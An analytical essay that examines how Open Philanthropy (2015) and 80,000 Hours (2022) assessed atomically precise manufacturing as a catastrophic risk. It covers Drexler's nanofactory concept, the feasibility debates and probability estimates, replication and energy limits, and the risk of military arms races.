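# Atomically precise manufacturing as a catastrophic risk: the assessments by Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours

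## What is atomically precise manufacturing, and who assessed its risks?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for building large objects from molecules, with every atom in its intended place. The American engineer Eric Drexler described its principles in a 1981 paper and developed them in two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. A working system would probably make many goods, including weapons, far cheaper. Writers on global catastrophic risks (risks of harm large enough to disrupt civilisation worldwide) have therefore considered APM a possible risk of this kind since at least 2008.

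Two organisations from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, have examined APM. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, considered whether APM deserved more of its attention. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked in 2022 whether anyone should work on it.

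### The nanofactory

Drexler envisions mature APM as a machine he calls a nanofactory, the size of a desktop or larger. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) summarises his account of how it would work. The nanofactory would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Vast arrays of devices tens to hundreds of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, the width of a few atoms) would bind the molecules, and motors and gearboxes would carry them to where they should react. Larger machines would join the resulting blocks into bigger parts, and so on up to objects of ordinary size. A data file would specify the product, as it does for a 3D printer.

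The machinery in a nanofactory would control which molecule reaches which site, and in what order. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a flask collide at random, and the chemist relies on their shapes and affinities to get the right reaction.

Drexler roughly calculated that a line carrying parts one nanometre apart at 10 centimetres a second would deliver 100 million parts a second. He reduced this to a million operations a second to allow for the long chains of devices and the larger assembly machinery that a whole factory needs. Even with this reduction, he estimated that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, given enough energy and cooling.

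That figure seems less strange given how small the devices are. At a million operations a second, a device performs a billion operations in 1,000 seconds. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side holds fewer than 200 million atoms, so a device of that size would process several times its own volume of material in that time, even if each operation added only a single atom. This assumes that a device can reliably perform a million operations a second, which is a large part of what the sceptics doubt.

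*Nanosystems* gives a more cautious figure for copying, with production systems that double in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. At that rate, one factory would still become about a thousand in 28 hours. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reproduces this target with twelve others from the book, including assembling a one-kilogram object in the same time and building computers that carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt. The staff admitted that they did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of these targets. They took from the list the general claim that the technology would allow very precise manufacturing, very powerful computers, very stiff materials and fast assembly from raw materials.

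### Neighbouring ideas

The word "nanotechnology" is now used for much that has little to do with nanofactories. The US government's definition covers the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That includes carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold into a designed shape. Neither is APM, because neither allows anyone to program the manufacture of large objects.

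"Molecular nanotechnology" is closer to APM and causes more confusion. It is the broader, looser idea in *Engines of Creation*, in which tiny mobile "assemblers" bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. One of the book's section headings uses the phrase "universal assembler", and critics such as the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley attacked the proposal as though it required a machine that could make anything. In the January 2015 interview, Drexler replied that he had never meant universality in that strong a sense. He pointed out that the same book says assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and added that APM does not include a universal assembler. His correction is fair, but the critics had some excuse, because the book also says that assemblers will let us build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

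Drexler now describes a narrower form of APM. Individual devices would have to specialise in particular molecules to work efficiently, so a factory would become general-purpose only by containing many kinds of them. He expects the output to include everything modern industry makes and more, though the range would still be limited. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes an early version that would work with building blocks of a few hundred atoms each, so the machinery would not need to handle atoms individually.

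The distinction had partly disappeared by the time the idea reached a general audience. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says that APM would build products from individual atoms and molecules and would be like "having perfect 3D printers that can produce anything". This is forgivable as a one-line explanation for newcomers, but it very nearly describes the universal assembler that Drexler disowns, and a reader who takes it literally will think APM is more dangerous and less plausible than the actual proposal.

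Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on "advanced nanotechnology", meaning any nanoscale machinery whose manufacturing power roughly matches or exceeds that of high-performance APM. Snodin chose this broader term because some future technology might rely less on stiff parts and mechanical positioning than Drexler's designs do and still have the same consequences. His probabilities, which 80,000 Hours borrowed, are therefore for something easier to achieve than APM itself.

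Researchers have proposed two routes to APM. The soft pathway, which Drexler favours, starts from biological molecules such as DNA and proteins that assemble themselves in water. These are used to build machines that are progressively stiffer and less dependent on water. The hard pathway starts from microscopes that move single atoms with a fine probe, a technique IBM researchers once used to spell out their company's name.

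Open Philanthropy confined its study to APM for two reasons. First, its staff knew of arguments that APM and molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other kinds of nanotechnology. Second, the evidence for feasibility was stronger for APM than for molecular nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy says the second reason came from Drexler himself, but it is still sensible, because *Nanosystems* argues from a smaller set of materials and to a stricter standard of proof than *Engines of Creation* does.

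### Three tests for comparing causes

Both organisations compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem, and tractability is how far extra work would reduce it. Neglectedness, which Open Philanthropy calls crowdedness, is how little work other people are already doing on it. Neglectedness matters because the first people to enter a field can usually take the most useful tasks.

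Effective altruists often express the tests as a product:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in effort) × (% increase in effort per extra person)

The three factors correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, leaving the good that one more person would do. Someone who joins a field with one worker increases its effort by 100%, while someone who joins a field of a thousand increases it by 0.1%. So one more person can in principle do more good on a small problem that nobody works on than on a large, crowded one.

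Both organisations used these tests to guide their judgement of APM, without putting numbers into the formula. The main headings of Open Philanthropy's report are "What is the problem?", "What are possible interventions?" and "Who else is working on it?". Feasibility and timing have no test of their own and are considered as part of importance. If APM is impossible, there is no harm to prevent, and if it is a century away, there may be little that anyone can usefully do now. These two questions are most of the difficulty in assessing APM, though they hardly matter for most causes, which address problems that clearly exist, such as malaria.

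### How Open Philanthropy made its assessment

Nick Beckstead, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, prepared the report of 5 June 2015. It was a "shallow investigation", the organisation's name for a brief study that helps it decide whether a cause merits more research. The original version, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, opens by warning that staff typically work on such an overview for a fixed amount of time, even if they have not answered every question, and that they do not vet it as closely as GiveWell's standard recommendations.

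The evidence consisted mainly of interviews with five people.

| Interviewee | Position at the time | Interviewed | Relation to Drexler's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Phoenix | Director of research, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | August 2014 | Proponent; co-author with Drexler of a 2004 paper |
| Adam Marblestone | Massachusetts Institute of Technology; scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy | August 2014 | Thought the basic idea compatible with known physics |
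| Philip Moriarty | Professor of physics, University of Nottingham | September 2014 | Sceptic who works on the hard pathway |
| Richard Jones | Professor of physics, University of Sheffield | September 2014 | Sceptic who favours the soft pathway |
| Eric Drexler | Academic visitor, University of Oxford | October 2014 and January 2015 | Originator |

Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined Beckstead for the second interview with Drexler. The staff also talked with Drexler informally, read documents he supplied and listened to three audiobooks, including his *Radical Abundance* (2013). For outside opinions, they used a 2006 review by the US National Academy of Sciences and a 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which each discuss APM in only a few pages.

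The Open Philanthropy report offers a small survey of opinion on whether APM is feasible. Open Philanthropy's staff described what the interviewees and the published reviews believed, because they had not carefully considered the technical arguments on either side and thought that doing so would take substantial further work. They had not thoroughly read the well-known exchange between Drexler and Smalley either, and relied on the interviewees, none of whom thought it conclusive. The report closes with ten open questions, including how much APM would cost to develop and whether anything done today could directly reduce the risk.

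The method is reasonable for a study meant to decide whether to study further, but it is a mistake for later readers to treat the result as a finding about the technology.

### How 80,000 Hours made its assessment

Benjamin Hilton wrote the 80,000 Hours article in July 2022. It is a short "problem profile", the organisation's term for an article that assesses how pressing a world problem is for someone choosing a career. Hilton drew mainly on Open Philanthropy's report and Snodin's forum post of May 2022. His descriptions of the military dangers follow both closely, and he took from Snodin the probabilities that the technology is possible and that it will arrive by 2040.

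Snodin was better placed than most to make such estimates. He has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry from Oxford, according to his biography in *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*. He had done about nine months of full-time work on the subject over a twenty-month period. He still called his estimates very rough and unstable. Hilton repeated that caution for the 2040 figure but not for the feasibility range.

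The 80,000 Hours profile adds a judgement about careers to other people's research, but no new evidence on the technology itself. In the seven years between the two assessments, the evidence grew by roughly one person's part-time research.

### Drexler at Oxford and afterwards

Drexler, who produced much of this evidence, spent the 2010s at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute was one of the main centres for the study of catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Drexler joined in 2011.

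Other records give Drexler a different title for the early years. When Open Philanthropy interviewed him in 2014 and 2015, he was an academic visitor with the Oxford Martin School's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. He appears as a researcher at the institute only in the notes of September 2016, which also list him as an Oxford Martin senior fellow. The Oxford Martin programme also began in 2011, and the School used it to channel £1.2 million to the institute between 2012 and 2014. Sandberg's captions place Drexler at an institute seminar in May 2012. Most likely he worked at the institute from 2011 under the programme's title and took a formal post there by 2016, which would fit both accounts.

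He arrived as a theorist of nanotechnology and published *Radical Abundance*, his updated case for APM, in 2013. In 2016 he and Marblestone organised a workshop, supported by the US Department of Energy, on a molecular 3D printer that might serve as a first step on the soft pathway. He also worked outside nanotechnology, writing a 2018 paper with Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord on why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. AI took a growing share of his time, and a biography from these years, *Eric Drexler*, gives his post as senior research fellow for an initiative on artificial intelligence and machine learning. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement lists among its major works his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, without needing a single agent that pursues its own goals.

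Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

Drexler is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. In *About the Author*, he says his work there concerns the geopolitical consequences of advanced AI and other transformative technologies. He also continues to work on his older subject. In 2025 he announced the first full version of the Molecular Systems Engineering Platform (MSEP), free software for designing molecular machines and simulating how they move, and disclosed that he had helped to support and steer the project. A foundation set up in February 2025 manages donations, and MSEP.one (2025) credits the Astera Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs with supporting the work.

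The software runs on a video-game engine, and users build structures atom by atom on a screen. Drexler acknowledges in *MSEP* that present-day chemistry cannot make the dense, patterned structures the software displays. He expects advanced AI to remove the obstacles eventually, and wants people to explore the designs before then.

### How far the evidence has a single origin

Beckstead disclosed at the end of the 2015 report that he had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Snodin did much of the work for his article on APM while he was a senior research scholar at the institute, before he moved to the think tank Rethink Priorities. Hilton's profile relies on Beckstead's report and Snodin's article. Open Philanthropy took up APM partly because surveys of global catastrophic risk discussed it. The example it cites is a 2008 chapter that Phoenix, one of its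 five interviewees, wrote with Mike Treder for a volume edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Sandberg counts that volume among the institute's key early achievements.

Open Philanthropy also funded the institute, granting it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 and becoming its most important funder. Those grants cannot have influenced the 2015 report, but Snodin began his study at an institute that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose report he was building on.

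The 2015 report relies heavily on Drexler. Of the 56 notes in the version on GiveWell's site, 22 cite his books or interviews, 10 cite Jones and 4 cite Moriarty. Beckstead acknowledged this reliance, explaining that very little work existed in the field and that Drexler had done a substantial fraction of it.

The reason is a good one. Moriarty, a critic, told GiveWell that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive summary of the criticism. Much of the technical case against APM was on Jones's blog, including a debate of about fifty pages between Moriarty and Phoenix. An investigator with limited time could hardly have avoided Drexler, and Beckstead did seek out the two physicists best able to disagree with him. But no choice of interviewees could have removed one selection effect. Scientists who think an idea is hopeless seldom spend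 years studying it, so the people who know APM best will tend to be those who take it seriously.

The definition of APM is Drexler's alone, which is unobjectionable because APM is his proposal. The dependence on him is weaker for feasibility, because Jones, Moriarty and the National Academy committee all reached their own views, and Snodin could judge the chemistry for himself. It is strongest for the military dangers, where Open Philanthropy's report relies mostly on Drexler and Phoenix. For two of its points, the examples of especially worrying weapons and the danger from small groups, the report's notes cite only unpublished conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

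Drexler's influence may have raised the estimated risk in some ways and lowered it in others. He has an obvious interest in people taking APM seriously, but he also told Open Philanthropy that the technology posed no danger of large-scale physical accidents, and he worried that a discussion centred on arms control would frame it badly. A report that relied less on him might have rated APM less likely but, if it worked, more dangerous. A safer conclusion is that the agreement between the two organisations should add very little to anyone's confidence. 80,000 Hours reached much the same view of the dangers in 2022 as Open Philanthropy had in 2015, but largely from the same evidence.

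## Could it be built, and when?

Open Philanthropy's staff found no scientific consensus on whether APM is possible even in principle. They knew of no generally accepted proof that it would or wouldn't work. The two official reviews they consulted came to different conclusions.

### What the reviews and critics concluded

The US National Academy of Sciences assessed APM as part of a review of the government's nanotechnology programme requested by Congress. Its 2006 report was inconclusive. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them. It thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions an APM system could perform, its error rate, its speed or its energy efficiency. It also found Drexler's work hard to judge, because he asks what future technology could do, while most scientists study what exists and most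 engineers design things to build soon. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect to the abstract models.

The four unknowns matter because a machine that could place molecules correctly, but only slowly and with frequent errors, would be a scientific achievement with little economic or military importance.

In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the idea, saying they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry. They based this on only the correspondence between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. They were also criticizing the universal assembler, which Drexler disowns, so Open Philanthropy could not tell whether their criticism applies to APM.

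Smalley's best-known objection has a similar weakness. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that there would be no room for them, and that atoms would stick to them. In the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that his proposals contain no such fingers and called the argument a straw man. That answers the objection as Smalley put it, but any tool that carries an atom still has to bond to it and then release it at the right moment, which experimenters have found hard.

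The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of APM was plausible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials, which may not contradict Drexler, who also discusses only a limited range. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a 2004 post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones accepted that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, because living cells are full of them. Open Philanthropy did not establish which features each interviewee considered realistic, such as production speed or the capacity to self-replicate. This is a serious gap because the dangers depend on those features.

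In 2022, Snodin partly filled this gap by separating three versions of APM from his wider category of advanced nanotechnology and roughly estimating the chance that each is feasible.

| Category | What it requires | Snodin's chance that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | Atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products | Already exists in nature: ribosomes build proteins this way |
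| Complex APM | Very stiff machines that work in a vacuum at high speed and feed larger assembly systems | About 50% |
| Consequential APM | Complex APM that makes a wide range of high-performance goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods in three days or less | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Any nanoscale machinery with roughly the manufacturing power of consequential APM, or more | 20–70% |

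Snodin deliberately set a lower standard for consequential APM than Drexler's claims of $1 a kilogram and three hours. Even so, he thought complex APM might never meet it, perhaps because the machinery would be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain. He reads Jones as accepting that something like complex APM is feasible but doubting that it could perform as Drexler says, which would make performance the main point of dispute.

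The 80,000 Hours profile quotes only the 20–70% figure, which is Snodin's estimate for the wider category. The table shows that Snodin's estimate for consequential APM itself is about a third as high, but the profile doesn't mention this.

### The soft pathway

Drexler, Jones and Marblestone all thought the soft pathway was more promising. Drexler's first machine on this route would be a 3D printer made of biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. Tiny light-controlled stepper motors would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head might remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on a surface, so that a building block drifting in the water would bind only there.

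Heat makes soft parts like these jiggle too much to position small molecules accurately, so the printer would mainly make stiffer successors. Once the successors worked without water, they would have to mechanically carry every molecule that random motion had previously delivered.

Jones doubts that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones. He told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how to make the transition, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. His doubt deserves weight because he favours the soft approach. It also makes success with soft machines weaker evidence that nanofactories could be built.

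Marblestone and Drexler's 2016 workshop focused on the first step. They told Open Philanthropy afterwards that a research programme might be able to build a first molecular 3D printer in the near term. The printer would show that a molecular device can move to a specified position on command and direct a chemical reaction there. It could direct the reaction by holding a building block against the chosen site, or by activating the site and letting a block arrive by itself.

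Either method would differ from DNA origami, in which the strands encode the design, because the printer would receive its instructions from outside. The blocks could therefore be simpler, and one type could serve many purposes. A few milligrams of components would yield about a trillion printers, all following the same signals.

Participants had difficulty finding a use for a first printer. Most concluded that conventional methods could also make anything it could produce, and that more ambitious products would be too hard for a first project. By the second day they agreed that the demonstration could attract interest and funding for its own sake.

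Marblestone estimated that substantial progress towards a demonstration would cost about $10 million per laboratory over five years, or $50 million in all. Drexler thought an effective prototype would take three to six research groups and $10–20 million a year for three to five years, or $30–100 million in total. Both estimates cover only the printer, and neither man estimated the cost of the much longer process of getting from there to a nanofactory.

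Snodin wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet demonstrated positional assembly with large protein structures, though he thought a recent grant might soon produce a demonstration with DNA. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato describe DNA boxes, gears and rotors, as well as flat DNA structures with about 200 separately addressable points in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. Those points are six or seven nanometres apart, whereas Drexler and Marblestone want one nanometre from a printer. Shvydun and colleagues consider scaling up a huge barrier, because a larger structure built from the bottom up has more places to fail.

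AI has helped most with proteins. Snodin named AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as relevant to the soft pathway, and AI tools can now also design new proteins. Better proteins would make better parts for a first printer, but they would help much less with the step Jones doubts, because the later machines would be made of stiff materials quite unlike the proteins these tools are trained on.

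### The hard pathway

Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard pathway, which Drexler rejected. In the 2016 conversation, Drexler said that individual reactions with a microscope probe had been hard to achieve and unreliable even when they worked. An object of any size would need a long sequence of them, and because the reactions are irreversible, one mistake could ruin it. He had seen no credible plan for building a three-dimensional mechanical device this way. Nobody could run many probes at once either, since each molecular tool needs a connection to large control equipment.

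*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 forum post by a computational physicist, traces the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They planned to assemble complex structures from diamond and related materials, run the process in parallel by 2023, and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of the project's output was theoretical.

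One of its papers illustrates the letting-go problem. The researchers simulated a tool that would press a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and then withdraw. The pair bonded easily to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, removing the carbon with it took less energy than leaving the carbon on the surface. The transfer failed in four out of five simulations with a germanium tool and in every simulation with a silicon tool. A later paper reported reliable transfer in a more advanced simulation, though the physicist found this surprising.

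Moriarty, a physicist, led the only experimental team. He had criticised the idea in 2004 but later agreed to test it. After ten months, his group had a few poorly resolved images of a diamond surface. It then moved to silicon and built an atomic-scale mechanical switch. In 2023, Moriarty concluded that research on building with diamond in this way was "fairly dead".

It has since revived on silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), by Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues including Freitas and Merkle, introduced a new method from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The company is almost certainly the "project at Canadian Bank Note" that Snodin listed in 2022 as one of the two main efforts directed at advanced nanotechnology. Normally a microscope's probe acts on a flat sample, and nobody can know the exact arrangement of atoms at its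 tip. In the inverted mode, specially designed molecules on a surface serve as the tools.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the method to transfer pairs of carbon atoms from such molecules to chosen sites on hydrogen-coated silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports using the same method to add carbon to bare silicon at controlled positions and to remove silicon atoms from the surface, and presents the resulting structures as the first of their kind.

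This is progress on the first of Drexler's objections, the difficulty of the individual reactions. Removing atoms might also be a way to correct some mistakes. The objections about long sequences and parallel operation remain. A single probe placing one atom a second would take more than five years to build a cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side, and Drexler's designs require a million operations a second from each of a vast number of devices.

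### Forecasts

Drexler and Phoenix gave Open Philanthropy the shortest timelines. They thought that substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed might make it possible, within a decade, to develop APM powerful enough to be dangerous or to change society. Drexler did not expect APM in that time unless scientists' perceptions and research priorities changed. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone all thought it was further away. More than a decade has passed without the kind of programme Drexler and Phoenix had in mind, so their estimate remains untested.

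Peter McCluskey, who had been involved in a relevant start-up about 20 years earlier, made a similar estimate in the comments on Snodin's article. He guessed that developing atomically precise manufacturing would take less than ten years and cost about a billion dollars, given an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme. He could not see what would prompt anyone to create such an organisation.

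Snodin's own median date for advanced nanotechnology was 2110, assuming it is feasible. If there is a 50% chance that it is feasible, the chance of arrival by 2110 is only 25%. He guessed that the world had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, so his median date requires progress to speed up several times over. Snodin also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who guessed in 2013 that something roughly equivalent would take 100 to 300 years.

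For arrival by 2040, Snodin considered two cases. In the first, transformative AI (AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution) comes first and speeds up the work:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (advanced nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (it follows before 2040, given the other two) ≈ 3%

In the second case, advanced nanotechnology arrives without transformative AI before it. He put this at 1–2%, for a total of 4–5%. Daniel Eth, a former colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, independently guessed 1% for roughly the same case.

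80,000 Hours quotes only the 4–5% total, then adds that automated research might bring APM much sooner and that work done now might not be relevant if that happened. A reader could easily take 4–5% as the chance without automated research, but most of that figure already depends on it. By the profile's own reasoning, the 1–2% that doesn't depend on it is more useful to someone choosing a career.

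The total also depends heavily on expectations about AI. Snodin wrote in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that 16% now looks low. For example, raising it to 50% and changing nothing else makes the first case 10%. The 40% should probably rise too, because earlier AI would leave more time before 2040. The second case should shrink somewhat, because a world without transformative AI would be less likely. The overall chance would then rise to at least about 11%, nearly all of it dependent on AI, without any new evidence about nanotechnology.

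These figures are all for the wider category. Snodin guessed that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there was about an 80% chance it would not look like complex APM. Multiplying his 4–5% by the remaining 20% gives a chance of just under 1% for something resembling Drexler's design.

### The case for a much lower number

One commenter on Snodin's article called even the 1–2% estimate astonishingly high and put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 below 1 in 10,000. The commenter argued that no current research programme leads to it by then, and that success would take several successive breakthroughs from a small number of researchers, without profit or an arms race to motivate them. The commenter also considered simulations too slow and inaccurate to replace much of the laboratory work.

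The commenter also disputed one of Snodin's reasons for taking APM seriously, that nobody has shown it to be impossible. The commenter argued that scientists who decide Drexler's scheme will not work have little reason to write a paper saying so, because it would not help their research or careers, and that taking part in the debate had not helped Smalley's reputation.

Snodin replied that 99.99% confidence is very hard to justify, because forecasts often fail due to unnoticed assumptions. He was thinking mainly of AI that is not transformative but still greatly accelerates science. He also saw a very small chance that the problem is easier than it looks, since perhaps nobody has really tried. He accepted the point about incentives but still counted the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence.

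The commenter replied with technical doubts and expanded on them in January 2023. Some of the best real bearings, made from nested carbon nanotubes, seem to have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's figures. Precise control of a robotic arm is of limited use if the object it is building wobbles. The most accurate simulations are difficult to run for more than a few trillionths of a second of simulated time, so they cannot easily show whether a mechanism would run reliably.

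The commenter has the better argument about rebuttals. Few scientists have had a reason to look for a fatal flaw, so the lack of a published one is weak evidence that none exists. Snodin's caution about the probability is reasonable, but a general reluctance to be very confident is no help in choosing between 1% and 0.1%. The two also disagree less than it appears from their numbers. The commenter gave a roughly 1% chance by 2040 to a lesser technology, well short of Snodin's definition, that would make typically biological products perhaps a hundred times more productively than living things do.

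### Would anyone see it coming?

Open Philanthropy's interviewees believed that someone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by dangerous capabilities, unless they came from a secret "Manhattan Project". The interviewees disagreed about how plausible such a project was. In one version, a government would develop several component technologies at once and prepare designs to use as soon as the machinery existed. Open Philanthropy nevertheless listed the length of the warning period among its open questions.

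Snodin agreed that there would probably be many years of obvious activity by both companies and universities, much as in AI. He thought that informed people would probably notice even a secret project, for example because the relevant academics suddenly stopped publishing. He saw three ways he could be wrong: the engineering might prove much easier than it seems, AI that is not yet transformative might speed up the research, or transformative AI might do so. He thought the first would most likely happen through unexpectedly quick progress on the hard pathway, which produced the results of 2025 and 2026. Those results appeared in public papers, so for now they support the view that observers would notice.

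80,000 Hours gives the formation of commercial research groups as an example of a warning sign. Such groups existed before its profile was published, so their formation is no help in deciding when to start worrying. Snodin had already written that most of the well-directed money was going to two companies, Canadian Bank Note and Zyvex, and he guessed the total at $10–100 million a year.

The expectation of a long warning is also much less reliable if advanced nanotechnology arrives soon, when a warning would matter most, than if it arrives in 2110. Snodin points out that if it arrives within 20 years, progress will probably have been faster than anyone expected. About two-thirds of his probability for 2040 comes from the case in which transformative AI arrives first, where he says that "all bets are off".

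## How could it destabilise military relations or cause a catastrophe?

The case for treating APM as dangerous is mostly about manufacturing and does not depend on any particular weapon. Open Philanthropy argued that nanofactories could use common materials to make everything modern industry makes and more, including other nanofactories. They would also shorten the cycle of design and testing, because engineers could build each new part on the spot. A very small manufacturing base could then produce new weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers.

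Each of these abilities would remove a constraint on how fast countries can arm. A state that wants modern weapons needs mines, refineries and specialist suppliers, which its rivals can watch or cut off. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that even people in places without industry could supply a nanofactory with elements from the air and local materials.

Open Philanthropy guessed that especially worrying products would include new types of drones, and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that were much easier to produce. But a state that wanted a bomb would still need uranium, because a nanofactory rearranges atoms and cannot create elements.

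Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, expect better versions of conventional weapons, and also very small machines. One gram of material would be ample for a complex mobile device, so a ton would make a million. They also expect cheaper and more capable non-lethal weapons, which could make governments more willing to start a conflict.

### How fast could factories multiply?

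Drexler's figure of about 1,000 seconds for a nanofactory to copy itself is the shortest of several estimates. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* gives one hour for a tabletop factory. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, Phoenix used a day as an illustration. These differences matter less than they might seem to, because thirty doublings turn one factory into about a billion.

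| Source of the figure | Time to copy one factory | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2015 | 17 minutes | 8 hours |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 1 hour | 30 hours |
| *Nanosystems* | Under 2.8 hours | Under 3.5 days |
| Phoenix, 2014 | 1 day | 30 days |

Nobody could actually get a billion factories in eight hours, because they would run out of power long before that. Drexler suggested that a nanofactory might use five or ten times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires. For most materials that minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow. Suppose the minimum is 10 megajoules, the factory uses five times as much, and it weighs one tonne. Then:

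1,000 kg × 50 megajoules per kg ÷ 1,000 seconds = 50 megawatts

That is enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes. About 40 megawatts of it would become heat, enough to boil away 15 litres of water every second. After nineteen doublings, a little over five hours in, the factories would need about 26 terawatts to double again, compared with the 18 or so that the whole world now uses.

From then on, the factories could multiply only as fast as their owners could add power. The 2026 analysis does not cover APM, but it estimates that even a solar power system stripped down for rapid growth would take about ten days to a month to double. If the system had no storage or long-distance transmission, and every material were made with the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, it would still need about ten hours to generate the energy used to build it. Nanofactories might make lighter panels,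 but the same physical limits would apply.

The weapons argument still stands after this correction because it doesn't require a billion factories. On the same assumptions, a single one-gigawatt power station could power the production of about 1,700 tonnes of products a day, or 1.7 billion of Drexler and Pamlin's one-gram devices. The more serious doubt is whether the machinery could work at anything like the assumed speed.

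### Rivalry between states

Phoenix was most worried about relations between states. If one country had a long enough lead in APM, it might build new weapons so fast that it gained a decisive military advantage. Other countries might see this coming and start an arms race, or attack before the leader was ready.

If factories double every day, a country that starts a week before its rival has 128 times as many. The energy limit makes this lead less decisive, since the leader's growth slows when it runs short of power and the rival can begin to catch up. But a country with a temporary lead also has a reason to act before losing it.

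Phoenix thought that nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier to attack with than to defend against, because they could be so small, numerous and varied. A country that could not count on its defences might try to stop a rival from getting APM by devastating the rival's technological base or imposing very intrusive surveillance. Open Philanthropy was less sure that attackers would have the advantage, and left open whether some inherently defensive technology could neutralise such weapons.

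Nuclear deterrence currently offers some protection against this. Under mutually assured destruction, each side refrains from attacking because it expects a devastating reply. Phoenix doubted that governments could make the same calculation about a changing mixture of APM weapons and defences. Drexler and Pamlin compare nuclear technology and APM in detail, and several of the differences they describe are relevant to deterrence.

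| | Nuclear weapons | APM |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities needed | Large and specialised | Common and laboratory-sized |
| Critical resource | Special nuclear materials | Special design information |
| Judging a rival's forces | Possible, and changes are slow | Size and nature may be unknown, and changes can be rapid |
| Monitoring an agreement | Can require inspection of nuclear sites | Would require openness across several areas of research |

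Mike Treder, who worked with Phoenix at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, drew a similar contrast in IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*. He expected more countries to have APM weapons than have nuclear ones, and thought it would be nearly impossible to know how much a neighbour could produce. That uncertainty might make governments cautious, but it might also tempt them to strike. Phoenix added that a secret programme might not need top scientists, in which case other countries couldn't detect it by noticing that well-known researchers had stopped publishing.

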